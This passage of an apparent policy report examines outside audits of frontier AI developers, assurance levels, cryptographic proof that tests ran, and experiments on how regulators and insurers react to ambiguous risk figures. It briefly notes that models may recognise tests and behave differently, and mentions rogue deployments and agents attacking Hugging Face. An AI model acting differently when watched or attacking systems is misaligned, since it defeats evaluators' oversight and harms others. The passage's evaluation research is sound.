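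OpenAI announced its first arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, choosing Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms in some detail.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
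| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review of one chapter | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

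Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower in scope than METR proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

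Two of OpenAI's terms limit what the public can learn. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish the results. If that model behaved badly, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the unredacted findings, while an insurer would read only about released models.

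Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is probably that bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Still, METR's terms make a silent cover-up much harder than before, because if Anthropic redacted something important, METR could object publicly without revealing what it was.

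### Assurance levels

A common scale would help readers compare so many sets of terms. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system and is about the best that outsiders do now. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. At AAL-4, continuous verification would let auditors rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

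A reader can tell from the level which doubts remain. A regulator should treat a favourable conclusion at AAL-1 as conditional on the company having told the auditors the truth. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, at least in access. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since a thorough audit may find that its safeguards are poor.

Like the designers of Audit Cards, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, METR's assessment window for the *Frontier Risk Report* closed on 16 March 2026. The report came out on 19 May and warned that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust in the coming months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. A company insuring a developer in August would have needed a newer assessment.

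### Proof that a test took place

Cryptography and special hardware can reduce the need to trust an auditor. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, an inspector can later confirm that the developer is running the model that evaluators tested. Publishing hashes of the questions and the pass mark before the test would likewise show that nobody changed them afterwards.

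Hardware can show which program and inputs produced a result. Some processors contain a secure enclave, a sealed area that runs a program where the machine's owner can't reach it. The chip records the result with hashes of the program and its inputs, then signs the record using a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone who checks the signature can confirm that a particular program, model and set of questions produced the score, without seeing the model or the questions. They have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken into several enclave designs. A zero-knowledge proof gives a similar guarantee mathematically, without relying on trusted hardware, but proving a long test of a frontier model would take far more computing than running the test.

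These methods can confirm that the developer ran the stated test and reported the result correctly, but not that the proxy task was necessary for the harm or that the elicitation was adequate. They also may not show that the result was typical. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a test on each attempt. A developer that runs the test ten times has about a 97% chance of at least one pass, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, and could publish a valid proof of a single passing run. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit in advance to reporting every run, and someone would have to check for unreported runs on other machines.

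A model can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests and reduced their pollution during them, so a cryptographic proof that a car had passed would have been valid even though the car polluted more on the road. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making AI evaluations resistant to deception. With frontier models, the deception need not come from the company, because the models themselves increasingly identify situations as possible tests.

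### What binds the companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding", and it does not cover how auditors should work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presents its November arrangements as support for its commitments under the accord. A signatory can therefore choose its assessors, negotiate their access and count the result towards its pledge.

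California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. NPR describes outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act as a recommendation, not a requirement.

Evaluators have proposed their own terms. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In its own proposal, METR added private interviews with staff. These requests have no legal force either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that changing the balance of power would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Specifying the extent seems essential, because a law that merely required an auditor could be satisfied by four days' access to a model that refuses dangerous requests.

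### Whether an auditor only moves the opacity

A sceptical insurer could rightly object that an attestation from an auditor whose methods and terms nobody knows only replaces one process the insurer cannot inspect with another. The insurer cannot examine METR's undisclosed source on Mythos 5.1 or Anthropic's own records. In the invented example, a reader who thinks m could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9 still has a range of 0.5% to 10.0% after an approval, almost as wide as before.

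But an auditor can disclose much more about its own work than the developer can about the model. It would rarely help an attacker or a competitor to know how many days the audit took, which models were tested, what access was refused and who funded the auditor. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. With such details, a reader can judge whether m is nearer 0.1 or 0.9.

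An auditor's past record would be of limited help in judging its audits. If every model it approved had a 1% yearly chance of a serious incident, the chance of seeing none in a combined ten years of use would be about 90%. If the yearly chance were 5%, the chance of seeing none would still be about 60%. Regulators could learn more by planting known problems in models or records and counting how many an auditor finds, as Anthropic's researchers did with the company's own audits.

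A second auditor also helps. If each auditor approves half of all unsound processes and their mistakes are independent, a second approval raises the probability that the process is sound from 67% to 80%, and the top of the reader's range falls from 7.3% to 4.8%. OpenAI's four assessors provide little of this benefit because they mostly study different questions. A regulator who wanted it would have to ask two of them to examine the same claim separately.

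## Whether disclosure reduces ambiguity

When a developer describes its tests or an auditor describes the terms of its audit, the disclosure can change the range of probabilities that the evidence supports, how much ambiguity the reader perceives, and how much the reader trusts whoever wrote the document. These don't always change together.

In the earlier example of a clean test result, the probability that the model had a dangerous property was 1.2% if the test's detection rate was 0.9, and 8.6% if it was 0.2. A board member who reads only that the developer tested the model thoroughly might assume the higher detection rate and conclude that the probability is 1.2%. If the board member then learns from an appendix that nobody measured the detection rate, they have to allow for the whole range from 1.2% to 8.6%. They are now less certain, and should be, because the evidence never justified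 settling on 1.2%.

Other appendices would have other effects. The figures are again invented.

| What the appendix contains | Range the evidence supports | What a trusting reader perceives |
|---|---|---|
| No appendix | 1.2% to 8.6% | 1.2% |
| An admission that nobody measured the detection rate | 1.2% to 8.6% | 1.2% to 8.6% |
| Results from planted problems that put the rate between 0.5 and 0.7 | 3.4% to 5.5% | 3.4% to 5.5% |
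| Forty pages on the audit's software and staff | 1.2% to 8.6% | Probably still about 1.2% |

Only the planted problems narrow the range that the evidence supports, and they put the risk at roughly three to five times what a trusting reader had assumed.

Any of these appendices could raise or lower trust. When a developer admits a gap, some readers will give it credit and others will wonder what else it failed to measure. A developer that mainly wants to reassure people therefore has little reason to admit a gap, though it has some reason to write the forty pages.

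Most of the evidence on how people respond to such disclosures comes from economics laboratories, climate policy, university admissions and consumer markets. No subjects in the experiments described here received a model report.

### Signals with more than one meaning

A smoke alarm that misses one fire in ten is a noisy signal with a known error rate. An ambiguous signal is harder to use, because the reader doesn't know its error rate or can interpret it in several ways. In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2020) give the example of policymakers in the COVID-19 pandemic, who needed the fatality rate among everyone infected but based their decisions on the rate among people who had tested positive.

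Suppose that 2% of confirmed patients died and that nobody died undiagnosed. The overall fatality rate was 1% if half of all infected people had a confirmed diagnosis, and 0.2% if only a tenth did. A million more records of confirmed patients would make the 2% very precise but would not narrow the range from 0.2% to 1%. Similarly, more test questions would not resolve an insurer's doubt that a model behaves the same way outside the test.

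Sometimes a signal widens the range whatever it turns out to be, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. Harmless models pass a certain behaviour test 75% of the time, because they make honest mistakes. Nobody knows whether misaligned models pass only half the time or recognise the test and always pass. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the model is misaligned:

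| Test result | If misaligned models pass half the time | If misaligned models always pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 6.9% | 12.9% |
| Fail | 18.2% | 0% |

Before the test, the reader had a single estimate of 10%. Afterwards the reader has a range, which is 6.9% to 12.9% if the model passes and 0% to 18.2% if it fails. Both ranges contain 10%, so the reader can't tell whether the result should raise or lower the estimate. A board that rejects any model whose probability might exceed 12% would approve this one before the test and reject it after either result.

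Dilation arises when the reader doesn't know whether the evidence should raise or lower the risk estimate. An unknown detection rate causes less trouble, because a clean result should lower the estimate at any detection rate above the false-alarm rate, and the reader is unsure only by how much. Publishing every transcript of the behaviour test would not settle whether the estimate should rise or fall, but showing how models with planted misalignment behave on the test might.

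Shishkin and Ortoleva tested whether people respond to dilation as the theory predicts in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (2019). Their subjects bet on an urn with known odds and then received a message about the outcome. A draw from a second urn, with an unknown mix, determined whether the message was true. If the bet wins half the time and the message is true with unknown probability q, the chance of having won is q after the message "you have won" and 1 − q after "you have lost". Either message therefore replaces a known chance of one half with one that could be anything from 0 to 1.

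Standard theories predict that ambiguity-averse people will value the bet less after any such message. In the experiment, the ambiguity-averse subjects did not change their valuations, while those who like ambiguity raised theirs substantially. The ambiguity-averse subjects may have ignored a message they could not interpret, which seems sensible when they already knew the odds.

A study by Kops and Pasichnichenko, summarised in *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022), found more discomfort with messages of this kind. People chose between two similar options and saw a message in both cases, but it affected the payoff of only one. They preferred the option it did not affect, even though the other paid slightly more in every outcome. Given a further choice, they preferred not to see the message at all.

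These results suggest that some people will ignore a confusing test result and others will pay to avoid it. Before doing either, a regulator should ask whether someone can find out what the result means.

### When the reader doesn't know the rule behind the words

A rating such as "low" is also an ambiguous signal if the reader does not know the developer's rule for choosing it. Kellner and colleagues studied such signals with 119 students at two German universities.

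A computer drew a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The participant saw one of three symbols and guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess. One symbol always meant the number was below 50. The other two covered the numbers from 50 to 100, which the researchers split at a cut-off. With a cut-off of 96, one symbol meant 50 to 96 and the other meant 96 to 100, and a ball drawn from an urn determined which was which. Some participants knew that the urn held equal numbers of red and blue balls, while others knew nothing about the mix.

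Someone who treats the colours as equally likely should guess 75 after either of these two symbols. A cautious person who prepares for the worst possible mix should guess about 83.9. The average errors show why:

| Guess | Average error if the number is between 50 and 96 | Average error if it is between 96 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 11.6 | 23.0 |
| 83.9 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The cautious guess has the same average error however the urn's mix assigns the symbols, but it puts far too much weight on a narrow range of numbers that is rarely the right one.

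Participants' guesses did lean towards the cut-off. Some of that was anchoring, a pull towards any number in view, which the researchers measured in separate tasks and subtracted. They then focused on the 57 participants who had shown they could update probabilities correctly. Among the ambiguity-averse ones, raising the cut-off by 10 raised the guess by about 1.3 when the urn's mix was unknown. Worst-case reasoning would have raised it by 3.5 to 4.2. Ambiguity-neutral participants showed no clear effect.

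This is weak evidence that the unknown mix caused the lean. The subgroups were small, and ambiguity-averse participants still raised their guesses by about 1.0 when the mix was known, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or 1.3. But the direction is plausible, and it matters for verbal ratings. If "low" usually means a probability around 1% but might occasionally mean 10%, a cautious insurer will give the 10% more weight than its frequency justifies.

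Some participants who did not know the mix proposed two to four possible mixes and saw how likely each symbol would be under each one. This made no significant difference to their guesses. Explaining what a rating could mean under several rules may therefore help a reader less than disclosing the rule itself.

Vague statements can also make readers feel better informed than they are. In *Signaling Probabilities in Ambiguity*, Vinogradov and Makhlouf ran five experiments with Ellsberg's two urns and gave people short messages about the urn whose contents were unknown. A typical message was that 12 earlier participants had chosen that urn. This gave no information about the balls inside, but ambiguity-averse people were more likely than ambiguity-neutral people to respond to such vague messages. Vinogradov and Makhlouf suggest that the message reduced the ambiguity that the ambiguity-averse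 people perceived.

Another message said that 12 of 20 people who drew from the unknown urn had won. This is evidence, but it is imprecise, since the Wilson interval runs from about 39% to 78%. People often responded to the success rate and ignored the imprecision, unless they saw similar messages with different degrees of precision side by side. A board member who reads "no problems in 20 trials" may also overlook the imprecision. Putting that result next to one from 200 trials would make the difference in precision easier to notice.

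### Why silence should count as bad news

A reader can sometimes learn from what a developer leaves out. Suppose five developers have audits with detection rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. If all of them stay silent, a reader assumes the average, 0.5, for each. The developers at 0.7 and 0.9 then gain by disclosing. The average of those still silent falls to 0.3, so the developer at 0.5 gains by disclosing too. That leaves an average of 0.2, so the developer at 0.3 also discloses. Only the worst developer has no reason to disclose, so a reader who understands the process assumes that a silent developer's rate is 0.1.

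Economists call this process unraveling and usually credit the argument for it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. If unraveling worked for frontier AI, regulators would have little need for disclosure rules.

It depends on strong conditions, however. Disclosure has to be free, and readers have to be able to verify it. Developers of frontier models can point to the danger of misuse and to trade secrets, and outsiders often can't check the figures they do publish. Developers also have to know the fact in question. Suppose that half of them never measured their detection rate, and that a reader would give each of those the average rate of 0.5. Developers with measured rates of 0.1 and 0.3 can now hide among them. The average for all silent developers is then about 0.41:

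(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.41

The first term is for the developers that never measured their detection rate, who make up half of the total. The second is for the two groups hiding a poor result, who make up a fifth of the total and have an average detection rate of 0.2. In the board member's example, a clean result from a silent developer gives a probability of about 6.4% that the model has the property, compared with 9.5% if silence proved a detection rate of 0.1. A developer with a poor result therefore benefits when readers believe that it may never have measured. A regulator could reduce this benefit by requiring every developer to state whether it had measured its detection rate, even if it kept the figure private.

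*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on disclosure from other markets. Unraveling is often incomplete in those markets because sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news or make it hard to understand. When nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthy food tend to use them, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. Prominent hygiene grades for restaurants improved hygiene and drew customers to the better ones. Public report cards in health care changed patients' choices, but they also led some providers to select patients in ways that improved their scores. An AI developer could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

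Readers also have to be suspicious enough to ask why a message is vague. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders could be vague about unfavourable information, and profited by misleading the receivers who did not think about why they were vague. For example, a developer with a detection rate of 0.3 could truthfully say that its rate was "at least 0.3". A suspicious reader would take the rate to be 0.3, since a developer with a better audit would have said so. A naive reader might assume 0.65, the midpoint between 0.3 and 1.

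When the game's rules required any disclosure to be precise, messages became easier to interpret, but fewer senders disclosed anything. Silence misled naive receivers too. A regulator who bans vague statements should therefore also list what developers must disclose, or some will stop disclosing anything.

### Experts who already have an opinion

Regulators and underwriters usually have a view before they read a report. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested how such people use scientific forecasts. They recruited 217 policymakers at COP21, the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. More than half were active negotiators, and eight were heads of delegations. The researchers repeated the experiment with 140 European MBA students who had trained for a simulated climate negotiation.

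Each participant estimated how likely it was that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, between 2 and 3, between 3 and 4, or above 4. Everyone then saw forecasts from the major climate models for a particular path of emissions and gave a second set of probabilities for that path. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three charts:

- a box showing the average forecast and the range containing the central 90% of forecasts
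- the same box, with a dot for each model whose forecast fell outside that range
- the same box, with a dot for every model

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly, and 61% moved towards them. Another 18% did not change any of their four probabilities. On average, policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their earlier beliefs. The students started from similar beliefs but ended closer to the forecasts.

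Policymakers were more likely to give answers close to the forecasts when they saw the chart with a dot for every model than when they saw the other charts, except for warming above 4°C. The format had no significant effect on the students. Participants found the three charts equally credible, so showing the disagreement between models did not seem to reduce trust in the forecasts.

Bosetti and colleagues could not say why policymakers changed their answers so little. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were, and negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some may also have considered how likely the emissions path was, which the question did not ask. The researchers consider it rational for anyone without special knowledge to adopt the forecasts. That seems slightly too strong, because climate models can share a mistake,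 and the spread between them would then understate the uncertainty.

The study measured how close people came to the forecasts, not how much ambiguity they perceived, but it is still relevant to presenting conflicting assessments. For the chemistry experts who disagreed about Mythos 5.1, the average score is like the plain box, and the three separate scores are like the dots. If regulators respond as the policymakers did, a developer should publish the separate scores. The students' results suggest that such formats should not be tested on people chosen only because they are easy to recruit.

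In other settings, experts may hardly respond to an uncertain figure. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models to predict admission, each from slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model.

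When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95% interval about −0.2 to +1.1), which was not statistically significant. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the true effect could still be a relative increase of around a quarter. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' judgement largely kept the arbitrary differences between the models from affecting admissions.

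The officers never learned that a second score existed, so the experiment does not show what disclosing the disagreement would have done. They also had plenty of other evidence from essays, recommendation letters and school records. A board member reading a safety claim usually has much less, so they may depend more on an arbitrary choice of test or grader.

### Better choices without more trust

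Erlei, Cau and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which separates better information from willingness to rely on AI. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, people could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, while earlier studies suggested that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own.

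Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones, much as a model can do well on a benchmark and fail in real use. The value of a high label depended on how common bad systems were:

| Bad systems among the ten | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Expected accuracy of such a system | Coins gained from labels, per ten decisions |
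|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 67% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 25% | 34% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

With nine bad systems, even a system with a high label was a worse choice than the participant's own judgement. Participants could have worked this out, because six low labels implied nine bad systems if two-thirds of bad systems had low labels, but many still delegated to a system. A regulator should expect the same problem with a published score, since it means little to a reader who doesn't know how often models with that score turn out to be dangerous.

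Labels improved earnings by helping people choose better systems when they delegated, but did not make them delegate more often. In terms of the three effects, labels improved the evidence without increasing reliance, the experiment's closest measure of trust.

With full disclosure, another 30 people saw everything they needed to identify the one good system among nine bad ones. They almost always avoided the bad systems, but delegated only 58% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. By delegating too little, they earned about a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust as possible reasons, but did not test them.

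Experience was a poor substitute for disclosure. Participants who saw no labels learned after every decision whether the answer was correct, but their estimates of how many systems were bad did not improve significantly over the experiment. Harm from frontier models is much rarer than wrong answers about hotel reviews, so a board member would learn even more slowly from experience.

### The cost of honest disclosure

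A developer that replaces a single figure with an honest range may lose customers. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online shopping game with 610 people. Participants could take a standard basket worth 20 coins or share personal data with an AI and get a basket worth 35. If they shared, the data might leak to a seller, who would then charge 30 coins more. Some participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

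With a 30% chance of a leak, the AI was worth using, because its expected payoff was 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26. Even at 50%, its expected payoff was no worse than that of the standard basket. A neutral version replaced the leak with a random surcharge that had the same probabilities and cost.

When participants knew the chance, about half used the AI in every version. When they had only the range, 56% used it in the neutral version, 42% when the leak would expose their preferences, and 34% when it would expose their age, gender and income. The range therefore put people off only when the harm involved a leak of their data. People who faced a leak also expected to feel more betrayed than people who faced the random surcharge, which may explain the difference.

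This gives a developer a reason to publish "30%" rather than "10% to 50%", even when the evidence supports only the range. Customers who feel that a developer is gambling with their safety could well react to a range as a shopper would, although catastrophic misuse is very different from a price increase and an insurer may react less emotionally.

Participants were willing to pay for certainty. The researchers let them bid on a label that would identify safe systems in a second round and so remove the risk. The label was worth at most 15 coins to someone who cared only about money, but people who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average. Those who had not used it bid 13.6. The label was perfectly reliable by design, but no attestation about a frontier model is perfectly reliable.

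Disclosure can reduce trust even when it contains no estimate of risk. Kickstarter, a website where the public funds creative projects, began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI in August 2023. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) compared projects that used AI with other projects before and after the change. They estimate that the policy cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. Projects lost less support when their disclosures were explicit and sounded authentic, and more when the tone was very upbeat. In follow-up experiments, an upbeat tone made people suspect that the creator was exaggerating what AI could do.

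Backers were reacting to the use of AI and perhaps to doubts about the creator's skill, so we can't infer much about safety claims from the size of the effect. The result on tone is more relevant, because a developer might surround an unwelcome finding with reassurance, which could make readers suspicious.

Trust may also depend on whether readers think the developer knows more than they do. Chen found that people came to prefer the ambiguous bet once nobody else knew more about it than they did. If that holds outside the laboratory, readers could become more willing to accept the ambiguity when a developer credibly admits that it doesn't know the probability either, even though the range of possible probabilities would be as wide as before. A board member might approve the model because the admission seemed fair, without having learned anything about the danger.

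### A trial with model reports

A direct test would need reports on models whose true condition the researchers know. They could plant a problem in some models, leave others unchanged, and have a team audit all of them, making some audits strong and others weak. The researchers would then write two reports on each audit, a short one with only a rating and a long one that adds the detection rate or a note that nobody measured it. Regulators, underwriters and board members would each read several reports, with the short or long version chosen at random.

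After each report, participants would give their best estimate of the probability that the model had a planted problem, and the lowest and highest probabilities they considered plausible. Part of their payment would depend on the squared difference between the best estimate and the truth (1 if the model had a problem, 0 if not), so an honest answer would earn the most on average. They would also decide whether to approve the model and say how much they would pay for an independent audit. The gap between the lowest and highest probabilities would measure perceived ambiguity, and the amount they would pay for an audit would be a rough measure of trust. The researchers could use how often each kind of audit had found planted problems before to calculate the range that the evidence supports.

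If disclosure works, the longer reports should narrow readers' ranges after a strong audit and widen them after a weak one. Researchers would have to analyse the two cases separately, because these opposite changes could cancel out in an average even if every reader had responded correctly.

Recruitment would probably be the main difficulty. If each person read only one report, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups with 80% power would take about 175 people per group. The Paris study had 217 policymakers for three charts, or about 72 per chart, so it could detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more. The study would need fewer people if each read several reports, but they might become more suspicious after learning from one report what another had left out.

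## How policymakers, insurers and experts react to unknown probabilities

Nobody has yet run a trial with model reports, so the closest evidence on regulators and underwriters comes from experiments in which climate negotiators bet on urns and insurers set premiums for floods. None involved frontier AI, but they help to answer whether people who judge risk for a living are ambiguity averse, as most people are with Ellsberg's urns.

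### Policymakers at the Paris climate conference

Apparent ambiguity aversion may partly be difficulty working out probabilities when a bet involves more than one stage of chance. In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy found that the students who avoided Ellsberg's unknown urn were largely the same ones who misjudged these compound bets. If policymakers are like those students, a regulator's caution about an opaque estimate could partly be an arithmetic mistake that a clearer explanation might correct.

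In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested this by interviewing 80 people from 49 countries at COP21, for about 15 minutes each. Forty-three were climate negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the others came from NGOs or research.

Each participant compared a known urn, holding 50 red and 50 black balls, with three other urns in turn. They picked a colour to bet on and then chose an urn, or said they were indifferent. A correct bet paid €50, but only one participant in 50 would play for real money.

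| Alternative to the known urn | What participants knew about it | Preferred the known urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip urn | A fair coin decides whether all the balls are red or all are black | 24 | 41 | 15 |
| Experts' urn | One expert says all the balls are red, another says all are black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| Unknown urn | 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion | 46 | 22 | 12 |

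The coin-flip urn tests whether people can handle compound probabilities. A bet on red wins with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, just as it does with the known urn, so someone who works this out has no reason to prefer either urn. The experts' urn also has two stages, but Berger and Bosetti didn't tell participants how likely each expert was to be right, only that both had excellent track records.

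Forty-six of the policymakers (57.5%) avoided the unknown urn. Of these, 22 were indifferent between the coin-flip urn and the known one, so trouble with compound probabilities cannot explain why those 22 avoided the unknown urn. But 34 of the 46 also avoided the experts' urn. Berger and Bosetti tested whether reactions to both two-stage urns predicted indifference to ambiguity, and only the reaction to the experts' urn was a significant predictor.

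They conclude that policymakers treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, and that this need not be irrational. Compound probabilities may still explain part of this difference, since 75% of the policymakers who disliked the coin-flip urn also avoided the unknown urn, compared with 54% of those who were indifferent to the coin flip.

Only 35% of the negotiators were indifferent between the coin-flip urn and the known urn, compared with 70% of the other delegates. Berger and Bosetti attribute this gap to country of origin and quantitative skill. They measured skill by how closely people followed the climate forecasts in the earlier experiment at the same conference, and accept that this may partly measure attention. Neither factor had a clear effect on attitudes to the unknown urn. A regulator who is better with numbers may therefore be just as wary as other regulators of an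 estimate with no visible basis.

In a similar experiment with 189 university students, 70% avoided the urn with unknown probabilities. The policymakers were somewhat less ambiguity averse than the students, though the payments also differed.

The design shows which option people prefer, but not how strongly. Someone who would switch to the unknown urn for an extra euro counts the same as someone who would give up half the prize to avoid it. The real stakes were also low, since a 50% chance of €50 with a one-in-50 chance of playing is worth 50 cents on average.

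### Actuaries

Actuaries calculate probabilities for a living, so they should be less prone to mistakes about compound bets. For *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti recruited 84 actuaries at an international congress in Berlin in 2018 and compared them with 125 social science students. The actuaries had 13 years of relevant experience on average, and 90% had at least a master's degree.

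The researchers used decks of cards and made some of the compound bets harder. In one, the deck was equally likely to hold 25% or 75% red cards. The chance of drawing red is again one half, but calculating it takes an extra step: ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.75 = ½. In another version, the researchers used the same two possible decks but did not say how likely each was.

Bosetti reports in *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else* that the actuaries avoided unknown probabilities as much as the students did. Students who had trouble with complex bets also tended to avoid unknown probabilities more, but there was no such link among the actuaries. An insurer should therefore not expect better mathematical training to make its staff comfortable with an unexplained probability.

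The two groups also differed in age, education and experience, so the equal averages could result from effects that cancel out. Still, if ambiguity aversion were mostly a calculation mistake, people with this training would probably make it less often than social science students.

### What insurers charge

In surveys going back to 1989, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and others found that underwriters and actuaries would charge higher premiums to insure against a loss when its probability was ambiguous. Laure Cabantous found the same among 78 French actuaries in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*.

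Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether the source of the ambiguity mattered to American insurers. The insurers imagined covering 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for each badly damaged home. In the scenario, two risk-modelling firms advised them on the probability of damage. The expected claims in the table give equal weight to both firms' estimates, or to both ends of the range.

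| Type of estimate | What the two firms say | Expected claim per home |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Both say 1% | $1,000 |
| Imprecise | Both say somewhere from 0.5% to 2% | $1,250 |
| Conflicting | One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,250 |

For a one-year policy, insurers would charge 25% to 30% more on average when the probability was ambiguous than when it was a precise 1%. An insurer who averaged 0.5% and 2% would charge 25% more. If insurers reasoned this way, dislike of ambiguity adds at most about 4% to the premium. An insurer who planned for the worst case would use 2% and charge twice as much as for a precise 1%, so these insurers were much closer to averaging than to assuming the worst.

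Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of the two estimates, √(0.5 × 2) = 1, which makes it twice the lower estimate and half the higher one. If an insurer regards that as the natural midpoint, the whole 25% to 30% is a charge for ambiguity. We cannot tell from the premiums alone which interpretation is right.

When the firms gave conflicting estimates, one-year premiums were 8.5% higher for floods and 13.9% higher for hurricanes than when the firms agreed on a range, but 8.3% lower for fires. Averaging the estimates cannot explain these differences, because the average was the same in both cases.

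Cabantous and colleagues had expected insurers to take disagreement between firms as a sign that at least one was incompetent, and an agreed range as a sign that the problem was hard. They think fires differ because insurers normally have plenty of data on them and so see the probability as less ambiguous. That might make disagreement less worrying, but it does not fully explain why insurers would charge less when firms disagree than when they agree on a range.

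The policymakers in Paris showed no special dislike of conflict, since slightly fewer avoided the experts' urn than the unknown urn. But their alternative to conflict was an urn with no estimate, while the insurers' alternative was a range that both firms supported.

Frontier AI has so little claims history that insuring it is more like insuring against hurricanes than house fires. Underwriters would probably charge more if one assessor put the chance of an incident at 1% and another at 5% than if both agreed on a range of 1% to 5%. This gives a developer a commercial reason to get its assessors to agree on a range before publication, and the insurer would then lose the chance to find out why they disagreed.

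Insurers also have a reason to charge more for ambiguous risks even if they don't dislike ambiguity. Suppose damage to one home has no effect on the chance of damage to another. With a known rate of 1%, an insurer of 1,000 homes expects 10 claims, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, the insurer expects 12.5 claims, with a standard deviation of about 8. The standard deviation is larger because an error in the rate affects every home at once.

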